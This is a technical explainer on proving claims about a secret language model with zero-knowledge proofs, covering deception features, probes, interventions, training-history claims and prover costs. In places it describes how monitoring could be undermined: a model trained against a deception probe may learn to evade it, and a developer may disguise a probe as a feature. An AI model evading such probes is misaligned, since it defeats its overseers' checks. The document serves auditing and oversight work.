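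The sumcheck polynomial is (7 + X)(2 − X), which gives 14 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, again adding up to 22. If the verifier then draws 5, it still has to check that A(3, 5) = 12 and e(5) = −3. The developer opens e(5) from the committed dictionary, as it would open a model weight. The value of A(3, 5) is a claim about the activations at layer 43, and the proof of layer 43 starts from that claim. This is a second way to tie the encoder to the model, and it needs no separate commitment to the activations.

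With 8-bit activations and encoder weights, the sum of 5,120 products is at most 83 million, far below p, so it fits in Solberg's field.

### The threshold and the count

Adding b = −5 gives feature values of −1 and 5, so the highest value in the small prompt is 5. The developer has to prove that this is the maximum without revealing which token it came from.

Solberg's method reads one entry of a list at a secret position. The prover commits to the position in binary, here a single digit s, and the value read is (1 − s) × (−1) + s × 5. The prover must also prove that s(1 − s) = 0, which ensures that s is 0 or 1. Otherwise, a developer could set s = 2 and read a value of 11, which no token in the prompt has. A table lookup for each token then confirms that the value read minus that token's value is not negative.

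The comparison with τ takes a yes-or-no flag f, which must also be 0 or 1. For a maximum M, the prover looks up

f × (M − τ − 1) + (1 − f) × (τ − M)

in a table of the numbers from 0 to about 16.8 million. If τ = 3 and M = 5, a truthful f = 1 gives 1, which is in the table. A false f = 0 gives −2, and in the finite field −2 is the same as p − 2, or about 2.1 billion. The table stops well short of that, so the proof fails.

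The developer adds up the flags for each group and proves that the first total minus 920, and 30 minus the second total, are both in the same table. A reader learns that the bounds hold but not the exact counts.

The prompts are spread over 125 proofs, so the verifier needs the totals without seeing the count in each batch. The commitments in Liang and colleagues' system make this easy. A developer commits to a number m by publishing m × g + ρ × h, where g and h are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is random. The sum of two such commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two numbers, so the verifier can add up the 125 commitments, and the developer has to prove only a bound on the total.

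| Step | Work for the 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 43 | About 21 billion multiplications by weights per token |
| Encoder row for feature j | 5,120 multiplications per token, or 10.5 billion in total |
| Highest value in each prompt | 2,000 secret positions, 2,048,000 lookups |
| Comparison with τ | 2,000 flags and 2,000 lookups |
| Final bounds | 2 lookups |

Everything after the first row adds less than a millionth to the number of multiplications, so nearly all the work of the proof is in proving the forward pass.

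### When the dictionary keeps only the top k

If the dictionary keeps only the 50 highest feature values, the developer has to show that at most 49 of the other 1,048,575 features have a higher value than feature j. The encoder row for j is not enough to show this.

Solberg already proves rankings of this kind in two places. When the model picks its highest-scoring next token, the prover subtracts each of the 152,064 candidates' scores from the winner's and uses a lookup to show that each result is not negative. The second place is in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. The prover commits to the lowest-scoring selected expert, marks every expert as selected or not, and proves that the marks agree with the scores and that exactly 8 are selected. A top-k dictionary has the same structure, with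 50 in place of 8 and 1,048,576 in place of 128. Whole-number scores can tie, so the statement also needs a tie-breaking rule. In Solberg's system, the lower index wins.

Calculating all the raw values takes 5,120 × 1,048,576 multiplications per token, or about 5.4 billion. That is a quarter of the work of the 43 layers. It is also a third of the number of weights each token uses in Meta's mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Maverick, which Solberg puts at 16.15 billion.

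The developer has to do all of these multiplications but doesn't have to prove them one by one. Liang and colleagues explain that the prover first uses the verifier's random numbers to collapse the activations and the weights, then runs the sumcheck on what is left. For a batch of 16 prompts, the collapsing takes about 5.5 billion multiplications, compared with 88 trillion to calculate the values.

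The results take the most work to prove. There are about a million per token, and Solberg's methods would need roughly three lookups for each, two to round it and one to compare it. Solberg's totals for Qwen2.5-32B suggest about 15 million lookups per token for 43 layers with prompts of this length, so ranking every feature at every token would add about a fifth to the number of lookups.

The developer can avoid most of that because it has no reason to lie in a way that weakens its own claim. On deceptive prompts it wants a high count, so only a "yes" needs a proof. To prove one, the developer shows that feature j exceeds τ and ranks in the top 50 at a single token. It therefore has to rank the whole dictionary at no more than 1,000 tokens instead of 2,048,000.

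On honest prompts, the developer must prove a "no", and the proof must cover all 1,024 tokens. At tokens where the raw value of feature j is at or below τ, the developer has nothing more to prove. Where the value is above τ but not among the top 50, the developer can show that 50 other features scored higher, which takes 50 encoder rows, or 256,000 multiplications. The developer must also prove that these 50 features are all different, for example by listing their indices in increasing order, because otherwise it could name one strong feature 50 times.

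How much this saves depends on how many honest tokens need the second kind of check, which varies by feature. The number reveals information about the feature, so a developer who wanted to hide it would have to pad every proof to the same size.

### Linear probes and their relatives

A linear probe needs the same proof as a ReLU feature, with the probe's weights in place of the encoder row. For the running claim, a ReLU feature is equivalent to a linear probe whenever τ is zero or more. A developer could therefore train a deception probe, write it into row j of the dictionary, and prove the claim about "feature j". The proof would be valid and the statement would be true of the committed dictionary, but the reader would learn nothing about what the sparse autoencoder found in training.

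Many probes combine the tokens of a prompt and then give a single score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the formulas for four types. These types would need the following proofs.

- A *linear probe* on averaged activations is cheaper than the running claim. The developer adds up the activations over the 1,024 tokens, multiplies by the probe's weights, and compares the result with 1,024 × τ, which avoids the division. No token needs its own lookup.
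- A *sparse-autoencoder probe* puts a linear classifier on top of a few selected features. It takes one encoder row for each of them if the dictionary is of the ReLU type, and a ranking if it is top-k.
- A *cosine similarity probe* asks whether the combined activation points more toward the average of the positive examples or the average of the negative ones. If the cut-off is zero, the length of the activation cancels out and a linear probe remains. Any other cut-off needs that length, and so an inverse square root, which the proof already handles when it normalises activations.
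- An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token. It takes two scores per token, an exponential lookup for each, and a division for each prompt, all of which also appear in the model's own softmax.

A developer may also want to prove how a probe was built. This is fairly easy for a probe like Anthropic's evaluation-awareness probe, whose weights are the difference between two averages of the model's activations. The developer includes the prompts used to build the probe in the statement, extends the proof of the forward pass to cover them, and proves that the weights equal that difference. A probe trained by gradient descent would need a proof of training, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have built for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. A developer who claims only that the probe separates the audit prompts doesn't need to prove how it was built, because that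 has no bearing on how well it separates them.

### Reconstruction quality

A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations badly is unreliable evidence of what they contain. A developer might therefore want to prove that the squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations is, say, at most 10% of the squared size of the originals.

With 50 active features, the decoder needs only 256,000 multiplications per token. The encoder takes much more computation because the developer has to rank the full dictionary at every token it includes. The one-sided shortcut doesn't help, since an error in any feature at any token can change the total. Using a random sample of tokens could reduce the computation.

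The developer can leave the encoder out of the proof by proving a weaker claim, that for each token the decoder can rebuild the activation to within 10% from some set of at most 50 features. This shows that the dictionary can describe the activations, which is arguably its most important property. It doesn't show that the encoder finds those descriptions, and the running claim is about what the encoder finds.

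The squares can be too large for the field. Solberg's activations are 24-bit numbers, and the square of one can reach 70 trillion, while p is about 2.1 billion. The prover would have to split the numbers into smaller pieces, as Solberg does for a 60-bit product in the sampling step. The field that Liang and colleagues use has about 2²⁵⁵ elements, which is large enough for the squares, but each multiplication in it is slower.

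*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* describes a more demanding setup, in which the rewritten activation replaces the original and the rest of the model runs on it. A developer could then prove how much worse the model predicts the next token. The proof must cover layers 44 to 64 twice, once with the original activations and once with the rewritten ones.

### Interventions

An intervention claim compares two runs of the model. Suppose the developer claims that subtracting α × v from every activation at layer 43 makes the model cooperate with harmful requests more often, where v is a direction related to evaluation awareness. The statement now includes α, a commitment to v, and the size of the claimed effect.

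The subtraction adds almost no work to the proof. The extended value of a sum is the sum of the extended values, so the verifier can split a claim about the changed activations into one about the originals and one about v, without a sumcheck. Removing a feature is slightly harder to prove, because the developer subtracts the feature's decoder column multiplied by the feature's value at each token, which takes one more multiplication per number.

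The extra proving work comes from running the model again. If both runs process the same fixed text, the computation in layers 1 to 43 is identical and needs only one proof. If the model generates its own text, the two runs usually diverge after a few tokens. From then on, the second run needs a proof of all 64 layers because its inputs are different.

| Claim | Layers to prove for each text |
|---|---|
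| Feature or probe fires on a prompt | 43 |
| Effect of an intervention on a fixed text | 85 |
| Effect of an intervention on text the model writes | 128 |
| The same, with one control direction | 192 |

The last row adds a control direction, like those in Anthropic's steering experiment, to test whether any disturbance of the model would have the same effect. Each control requires another full run.

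When the model writes its own text, the proof must also cover how it chose each token. Models usually pick at random from the likely options, so a developer who could rerun the model freely could keep the pair of texts that showed the biggest effect. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a seed in the public statement. The prover adds up the probabilities of the tokens listed before the chosen one, then shows that the random number falls between that total and the total plus the chosen token's probability.

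The last step is to compare the outputs. If the score is computed directly from the model's numbers, such as the probability of a refusal, the developer subtracts one score from the other and proves that the difference is large enough. Liang and colleagues allow for scores of this kind. Whether the model "cooperates with harmful requests" is harder to score, because someone has to read and judge the texts. If the texts contain nothing dangerous, the developer could publish those from both runs and let anyone grade them. Otherwise, it could use a second model as the grader, commit to that model's weights, and also prove that it ran the grader correctly on every text.

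## Which claims about a hidden model can be proved, and which have been?

The running claim is a count over 2,000 listed prompts, which makes it one of the easier claims to prove about a model. Developers also make claims about how often something happens in general, what a feature means, and how they trained the model. Whether a proof can support one of these claims depends mostly on the claim's logical form.

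A claim is provable if a program can decide it from committed data in a reasonable time. Developers' claims about model internals fall into roughly seven kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a proof can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement on named inputs | Feature j fires on at least 920 of these 1,000 deceptive prompts | All of it |
| Rate | Feature j fires on at most 5% of a large collection of honest prompts | The count in a random sample, which gives the rate with a known chance of error |
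| Effect of an intervention | Subtracting direction v makes the model more compliant on these texts | The size of the effect on those texts |
| Bound over a region | Feature j fires for every activation within 0.5 of this one | All of it, if the developer can find a certificate |
| Absence | No probe can read the user's politics at layer 43 | A version limited to one family of probes and a list of texts |
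| Meaning of a label | Feature j represents deception | Test scores that bear on it |
| Fact about training | The developer never trained against this probe | A version limited to the training steps that the developer committed to and proved |

### Measurements on named inputs

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for proving a model's benchmark score while keeping the model secret. The system converts a model from ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, into equations and produces one proof for each test input. Each proof contains a hash of the weights, so a reader can check that the same model answered every question. The researchers ran the system on models ranging from a linear regression to a transformer with 250,000 weights. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes,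 although different machines can work on different tokens at once.

The developer then decides how much to reveal. Publishing the bundle of proofs is simplest, but it exposes every answer. Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof that checks all the others and outputs only the score. South and colleagues point out that the bundle lets readers look for problems that nobody reported, such as poor results for some groups hidden by a face recognition model's good average. A developer proving the running claim has the same choice. The construction described earlier reveals only the two bounds. Publishing a yes or no for each of the 2,000 prompts would reveal at most 2,000 bits about a model with 32 billion weights, and readers could see exactly which honest prompts set off the feature.

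In one example, South and colleagues prove only the decoding step of a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then decodes the list back into an image. The proofs start from public points in the compressed space, so an inspector can choose a grid of points there and see what the secret decoder produces from each one. The same approach would let a developer prove what the last layers of a language model do with a given activation.

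Something close to a probe already exists in work on watermarks, secret signatures that owners plant in a model so that they can later show that a copy is theirs. Reading out the signature in public would reveal the secret inputs that trigger it, and a thief could then remove it. In *ZKROWNN* (2023), the owner proves with a zkSNARK that the read-out succeeds, and anyone can check the proof in under a second. DeepSigns, one of the watermarking schemes that the paper cites, stores the signature in the activations of hidden layers. To read it out, the owner averages the activations over the secret inputs, multiplies the average by a secret matrix, and rounds each result to a bit, which is the same arithmetic as a set of linear probes, one for each bit. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests, but does not show, that the components behind *ZKROWNN*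 could extend to large language models.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' audits can run any function. They tried a check for copyrighted images, a count of demographic groups, and a test of whether a recommender system was suppressing an item. In practice the developer has to agree to the function, because a function that printed the weights would also be valid.

All of these demonstrations used small models. Solberg has since proved measurements of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 128,000 times as many weights as the transformer South and colleagues used two years earlier. However, Solberg's proofs do not yet hide the weights.

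### From a sample to a rate

A developer usually wants to make claims about prompts in general, and the standard way to support them is to test a random sample. To test for suppression, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate how highly the recommender system ranks an item by comparing it with a random sample of other items. They choose the sample size, n, using Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that a sample fraction differs from the true fraction by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²).

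The proofs used 600 samples for an error of at most 5 percentage points and 14,979 for an error of at most 1 point. Both sample sizes follow from the formula if we accept a 10% chance of a larger error. The proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points, well below the limits from the inequality.

Suppose that the 1,000 honest prompts in the running claim are a random draw from a much larger collection, and that feature j fires on 30 of them. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 6.9% on the rate in the whole collection, and an exact binomial calculation lowers this to about 4%. A reader who sees "3%" and a valid proof can therefore conclude that the collection's rate is probably under about 4%. The one-in-twenty chance of being wrong comes entirely from the sampling and is much larger than any error in the cryptography.

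The inequality applies only if the draw really was random and the developer could not adapt the model to it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on public random numbers, while Liang and colleagues have the auditor pick the texts after the developer has committed to the weights. Someone also has to define the collection. A developer can commit to a list of a million logged conversations and prove a rate for that list. Nobody can commit to the deceptive prompts that people will write next year, so a claim about future use always includes a guess that they will resemble the old ones. (Whether the audit data are any good is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

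### The effect of a change

If the developer proves both runs behind an intervention claim, a reader knows the size of the difference between them for the texts, direction v and strength α used. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a change to a language model's activations. The closest systems change the input or the training instead.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) deals with LIME, a popular method for explaining a single decision. For example, a bank might have to explain why it turned down a loan. LIME tries many inputs close to the applicant's, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a linear formula to the model's answers. The formula's largest coefficients are the explanation. The bank can cheat by explaining a different model from the one that made the decision, or by adjusting LIME's settings or random inputs until the explanation looks harmless.

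Yadav and colleagues have the bank commit to the model's weights so that it can't change them undetected. To prevent either side from steering the choice of nearby inputs, the bank commits to a random number, the customer then sends another, and a hash function keyed with their sum generates the inputs. The settings are either public or committed. Fitting the formula inside the proof would be slow, so the bank fits it beforehand and proves only that no other formula could do appreciably better. On fully connected ReLU networks, making the proof took at most a minute and a half, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes.

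The customer then knows that the bank ran LIME honestly on the committed model. LIME may still describe that model badly, for instance if the decision depends on a combination of factors that no linear formula can express. Interpretability claims based on interventions have the same weakness. A developer can prove that subtracting v made the model more compliant, but this doesn't establish that v *represents* awareness of being tested, because there are other possible explanations, for example that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

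Control directions help here. Suppose the developer and the auditor generate 19 random directions together, as the bank and its customer generate inputs, and the developer proves the effect of each. If v were just another random direction, it would have the largest of the 20 effects only one time in 20. The test excludes only the explanation that v is no different from a random direction.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have probably proved the most ambitious change so far. In their counterfactual audit, they train a recommender system twice with different inputs or settings and compare the outcomes. The proofs cost $8,456. They compare this with the average fee of $13 million for a financial audit of a large American company, which is hardly fair, since a financial audit covers a whole company rather than one small model.

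### Every input in a region

Testing a model on a thousand prompts cannot rule out an exception on the next one, so a developer might want to claim that something holds for *every* input of some kind. But running the model on all of those inputs is usually impossible. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, there are more than 10⁵³⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens.

One calculation can sometimes cover every input in a small region. Take the toy feature from before, with encoder row (2, 1) and constant −5, which gives the activation (3, 4) a value of 5. If both numbers in the activation can move by up to 0.5, the value can move by at most 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, so it stays between 3.5 and 6.5. With the threshold at 3, the feature fires at all of the infinitely many points in this region. The verifier needs only the weights' absolute values to know this.

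Nonlinear functions make this harder, because the largest output no longer follows from a simple sum. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing method named CROWN, which bounds each nonlinear function above and below with straight lines. For example, a ReLU unit returns zero when its input z is negative and z otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output never rises above the line 0.75z + 0.75, which it meets at both ends of the interval, and never falls below the line z. Replacing every nonlinear function with its two lines turns the network into a chain of linear bounds that the prover can trace back to the input.

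The prover still has to show that the lines are valid at every point of the interval. For ReLU, checking the two ends is enough, because the function is convex. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, Zhong and colleagues check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. If the line crossed the curve anywhere in the interval, at least one of these checks would fail. Revealing whether the tangent points lie inside the interval would leak information about the secret weights, so their test doesn't reveal this. CROWN needs a lot of computation to search for good lines, but the developer does this outside the proof.

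PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, handles networks with 2.9 million weights. Proving took 226 seconds with ReLU and about 330 with sigmoid or tanh, on a single processor core, and checking took 10 to 14 seconds. An earlier system, FairProof, which lists every possible pattern of active units, handled at most about 100 weights. PANDA's timings leave out the masking that makes the proofs zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues estimate would add a small constant factor.

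PANDA has limits that would matter to an auditor. The bound holds only around one named input, so covering a hundred images takes a hundred proofs. It also applies to the whole-number version of the network, and Zhong and colleagues have tests, but no theorem, showing that rounding does little harm. They credit a rival system, Azkaban, with closing that gap. Finally, a failed attempt to prove a bound doesn't show that the network violates it, because the straight lines are looser than the curves they replace. At z = 0, the upper line in the ReLU example allows 0.75 where the true output is 0. This slack builds up across the layers of a deep network, and the bound may become too loose to be useful even if the network is well behaved.

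A language model is much harder to bound than an image classifier. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the number of units in a layer, and PANDA's networks have at most 1,024 units per layer. A layer of the model in the running example holds 5,120 numbers for each of 1,024 tokens, so the cube would be about 134 billion times larger if the method were applied naively. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations, whereas PANDA's test covers functions of one number.

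The region a claim covers is also hard to define for text. Small changes to an image give other images, but most points close to a word's activation correspond to no text at all, and a paraphrase may lie far away. Auditors would most like universal claims over regions such as "every honest prompt", but nobody can describe those regions with a formula.

Interpretability may help shorten universal proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, running the model on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs gives a complete proof without any understanding of how the model works. If researchers believe that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, they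 can instead check that a larger number always attracts more attention than a smaller one, which involves 4,096 pairs, and that copying works in the worst case.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore be used to test an explanation, and few interpretability methods have such a test. Their main obstacle was that an explanation leaves out small parts of the model's behaviour, and the proof has to assume that these add up in the worst possible way. Checking their proofs also requires access to the weights. A developer could in principle check such a proof inside a zero-knowledge proof, much as Zhong and colleagues do with CROWN, but the models involved are toys.

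### Claims that something is absent

It is easy to prove that something is absent from a finite list. In the copyright audit by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer compares the copyright holder's image with every image in the committed training set and proves that none is too similar.

It is harder to prove that a model lacks a representation. In the sycophancy example, an auditor can try only some of the infinitely many classifiers that might detect a user's politics.

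For linear probes, though, a developer can cover every possible probe with one proof. Suppose four prompts have activations of 1, 2, 1 and 2 (a single number each), and the labels are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The best linear probe, measured by squared error, has a weight of 0 and a constant of 0, so it predicts 0 for every prompt. A verifier can confirm that this probe is the best by checking that the errors sum to zero (−1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0) and that the errors multiplied by the activations do too (−1 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 0). When both sums are zero, no other weight and constant can do better, because squared error has a single lowest point. With 5,120 numbers per activation there are 5,121 such sums, which a verifier can check easily with sumcheck. Rounding would leave the sums slightly off zero, so a real proof would also have to bound how much better another probe could be.

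Nobody seems to have built a proof that no linear probe can detect a given property. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, some linear probe will almost certainly separate any 2,000 prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a claim of absence on that test set would be false for every property. The developer would need well over 10,000 prompts before the lack of a separating probe was evidence of absence, and each prompt needs its own proof of the forward pass.

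The claim would still cover only linear probes, on one layer and for those texts. The shortcut depends on there being a single lowest point, which more flexible classifiers such as small neural networks generally lack. A model could also spread the information over several layers or tokens. So one could probably prove that "no linear probe at layer 43 does better than this on these 20,000 prompts", but still not that "the model does not represent the user's politics".

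### Why a label is not a computation

A feature's label is an English sentence, and no program can compute whether it is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a self-driving car whose owner intends it to stop at stop signs. A programmer writes software that looks for stop signs and sends a signal. A certificate can show that the output came from running that software on a given input, but whether the software captures what the owner meant is a separate matter of trust.

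The running claim has the same gap. The program checks whether "feature j exceeds τ at some token", but the intended meaning is "the model is being deceptive". Ma and colleagues showed that reasoning features can track a few words rather than reasoning. If feature j does the same with deception, it could exceed τ when the model is not being deceptive, and the proof would still be valid.

Developers can partly support a feature's label by proving the results of more tests. For example, a developer could run the word-insertion test on honest prompts and prove how often the feature fires. If it fired rarely, the vocabulary explanation would look much weaker. Readers could ask for many such tests, each of which would exclude one wrong reading of the label.

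A more general test uses a second model as a judge, which reads the label and a text and predicts whether the feature fires on that text. The developer commits to the judge, or uses a public one, and proves that both models were run correctly and what share of the predictions were right. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 texts, half of which activate the feature, the judge might be right on 870. The proof would guarantee the 87% accuracy but not that "deception" is the right label, because the judge could score equally well with "secrecy" if most of the test texts involve both.

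Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for *oracles*, systems that bring outside data into a verified computation. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Likewise, a proof can guarantee that a judge's opinion is reported accurately, but it doesn't make a poor judge's opinion more reliable. The judge may even share the blind spots of the model that wrote the label, particularly if both come from the same company.

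The running claim avoids some of this because it refers to a list of prompts, each of which somebody has labelled deceptive or honest. If the prompts are public, readers can check the labels and disagree with them. This requires judging ordinary text, which people are good at, rather than interpreting a number inside a network. The resulting claim is narrower than "feature j represents deception", but readers can at least understand it.

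### Facts about training

Some of the most useful claims concern the model's training history. If a developer trains a model against a deception probe, the model may learn to avoid the activations that the probe detects, and a negative result is then weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Auditors would therefore like to know that the probe was never used as a training signal.

The direct approach is to prove the training itself. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), defined such a proof as showing that the developer holds a model and a dataset that match two commitments, and obtained the model by running a stated algorithm on the dataset. Their own system handles logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier and is a standard way to train a linear probe, so the result may matter for interpretability despite its modest scale.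 They used 262,144 records of 1,024 numbers each, which a developer could replace with activations. Ordinary training took about one second, while proving it took 518 seconds, after 3,690 seconds of checks on the data that could be reused for a second model.

A proof of training for a deep network has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass that works out how to change the weights, and the weight change itself at every step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have the developer commit to the training examples before public random numbers set their order, so that the developer cannot pick a convenient order. Training also needs more precise arithmetic than a forward pass alone, because each step changes the weights only slightly and crude rounding would erase the change. Going from 12 to 15 bits of scale raised the time to prove one step on one image from 48 to 328 seconds.

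*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) targets deeper networks. According to Liang and colleagues, its system takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps in a row would take about 100 days.

Liang and colleagues consider it hopeless to prove the training process itself for language models, so they prove the result of training instead. In their protocol, the auditor sets a range of acceptable scores. To illustrate, they cite published work in which further training on biomedical papers cut a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set the range so that the model passes only after this training. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted.

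This is useful evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the model gained that ability. A developer who trained on biomedical papers and one who stole the finished weights would both pass. Liang and colleagues say that a certificate should not be read as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety. The claim about the probe is entirely about provenance, so their approach cannot establish it.

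A complete proof of training comes closer. If every step from the random initial weights to the committed model is proved, and the stated algorithm contains no probe, then the probe was not part of the objective. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not protect against manipulated data, so a developer could choose examples that push the weights in the direction the probe would have pushed them. Interpretability tools can also influence training through researchers' decisions. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview used deception features when sampling transcripts from the model's later training. If researchers read such transcripts and changed the training data in response, the features would shape the model without appearing in the algorithm.

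Building a probe after the weights are fixed gives a weaker guarantee but takes much less computation. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor writes new prompts, and the developer builds the probe by averaging the model's activations on those prompts. The developer cannot have trained the model against that exact probe, because it did not exist yet. But the developer may well have trained against a similar one, since two probes for the same property often point in similar directions. The guarantee is therefore most useful for properties the developer had no earlier reason to probe.

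### How large the models are

| Work | What the developer proves | Model | Weights | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole training run | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 70 minutes, including data checks |
| South and colleagues | One output token | Small transformer | 250,000 | 46 minutes |
| Zhong and colleagues | A bound around one input | Image classifier | 2.9 million | 4 to 6 minutes |
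| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | Image classifier | 3.5 million | Up to 5.5 minutes |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step | Image classifier | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on a 512-token text | Language model | 13 billion | 2 minutes, added up from separate timings |

The times come from different machines and proof systems, so they show only the order of magnitude, and the network sizes are more informative. Provers have handled measurements at the scale of real language models. Solberg has run proofs on 32 billion weights, and Liang and colleagues estimate the time for 13 billion. The largest published bound over a region covers a network with about 1/11,000 as many weights as the one Solberg used.

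Training is an intermediate case. Xia and colleagues report a proof of a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, far larger than the image classifiers in the 2024 proofs. A developer who wanted to prove that a probe was never used in training a model would need such a proof for every step from the start of pretraining.

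## How much do the proofs cost in 2026?

Almost all the work of proving the running claim goes into the model's forward pass on 2,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens, or 2,048,000 tokens in total. The audit's cost therefore depends on the proving time per token. zkLLM (2024) took about 0.4 seconds per token on a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, takes less than 0.01 seconds per token on a model that uses about 16 billion weights for each token.

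### From zkLLM to DeepProve

Sun, Li and Zhang designed zkLLM around the two tools described earlier, sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for functions such as softmax. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens on a single 40-gigabyte A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one inference of a much smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system. Xia and colleagues put the time at 21.8 seconds and infer from the size of the matrices that the input was only 32 tokens long. At 0.68 seconds per token, zkGPT is slower than zkLLM, even though GPT-2 has roughly a hundredth as many weights as the model zkLLM was tested on. Much of the difference probably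 comes from the hardware, since zkGPT ran on an ordinary server processor without a GPU.

Both systems prove a single pass through the model, but a model that writes a reply makes one pass for every new token. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, proving each pass separately would cover about 375,000 tokens of input. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead proves one pass over the finished text, then shows that each token of the reply is the one the model would have chosen there. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so this pass gives the same activations as writing the text step by step.

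DeepProve handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first full system for this job and describe zkLLM as covering only certain components, such as softmax. (Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, which develops DeepProve, and Xia and colleagues list zkLLM as proving a whole forward pass.)

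DeepProve's shortcut helps with interventions in which the model writes its own text, but not with the running claim, because its prompts are fixed and the model writes no reply. At 174 tokens a minute, the audit would take more than eight days for GPT-2, which has about 1/260 as many weights as the model in the worked example.

### Attestable, Sable and FlashProve

Three faster systems appeared in the second half of 2026, each running on one GPU. In August, the start-up Attestable announced that it had raised $20 million and said practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" until it solved the problem. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT firm noze, examined the claim. In a technical post, Attestable reports alpha results for Google's Gemma 4 31B of 53 tokens a second on one text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 a second on four texts of 4,000 tokens each. As of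 12 August, the company had not published code or anything else that would let others repeat the benchmark. It also hadn't named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't check the security analysis.

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on 24 processor cores and one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU than the A100. Solberg's prover, Sable, also has public code and is slower on a model that uses twice as many weights per token.

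| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 32 (inferred) | Server processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Whole replies | Server processor | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Described as zero-knowledge |
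| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Whole replies | Server processor | 0.7 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Described as zero-knowledge |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | About 16,000 | One H100 | About 300 s, unreplicated | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | Claimed |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, 16.15 billion per token | 1,024 per request | One H100 | About 9 s per request, in batches | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 s | Yes, but not the architecture |
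| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |

The systems prove different things, so the table is not a ranking. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one new token after a window of 1,024. Sable checks a whole reply, including how the model sampled each token and when it stopped. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply against a looser rule, and Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to speed. These differences matter little for the running claim, because a feature's value depends on the forward pass, not on the next token.

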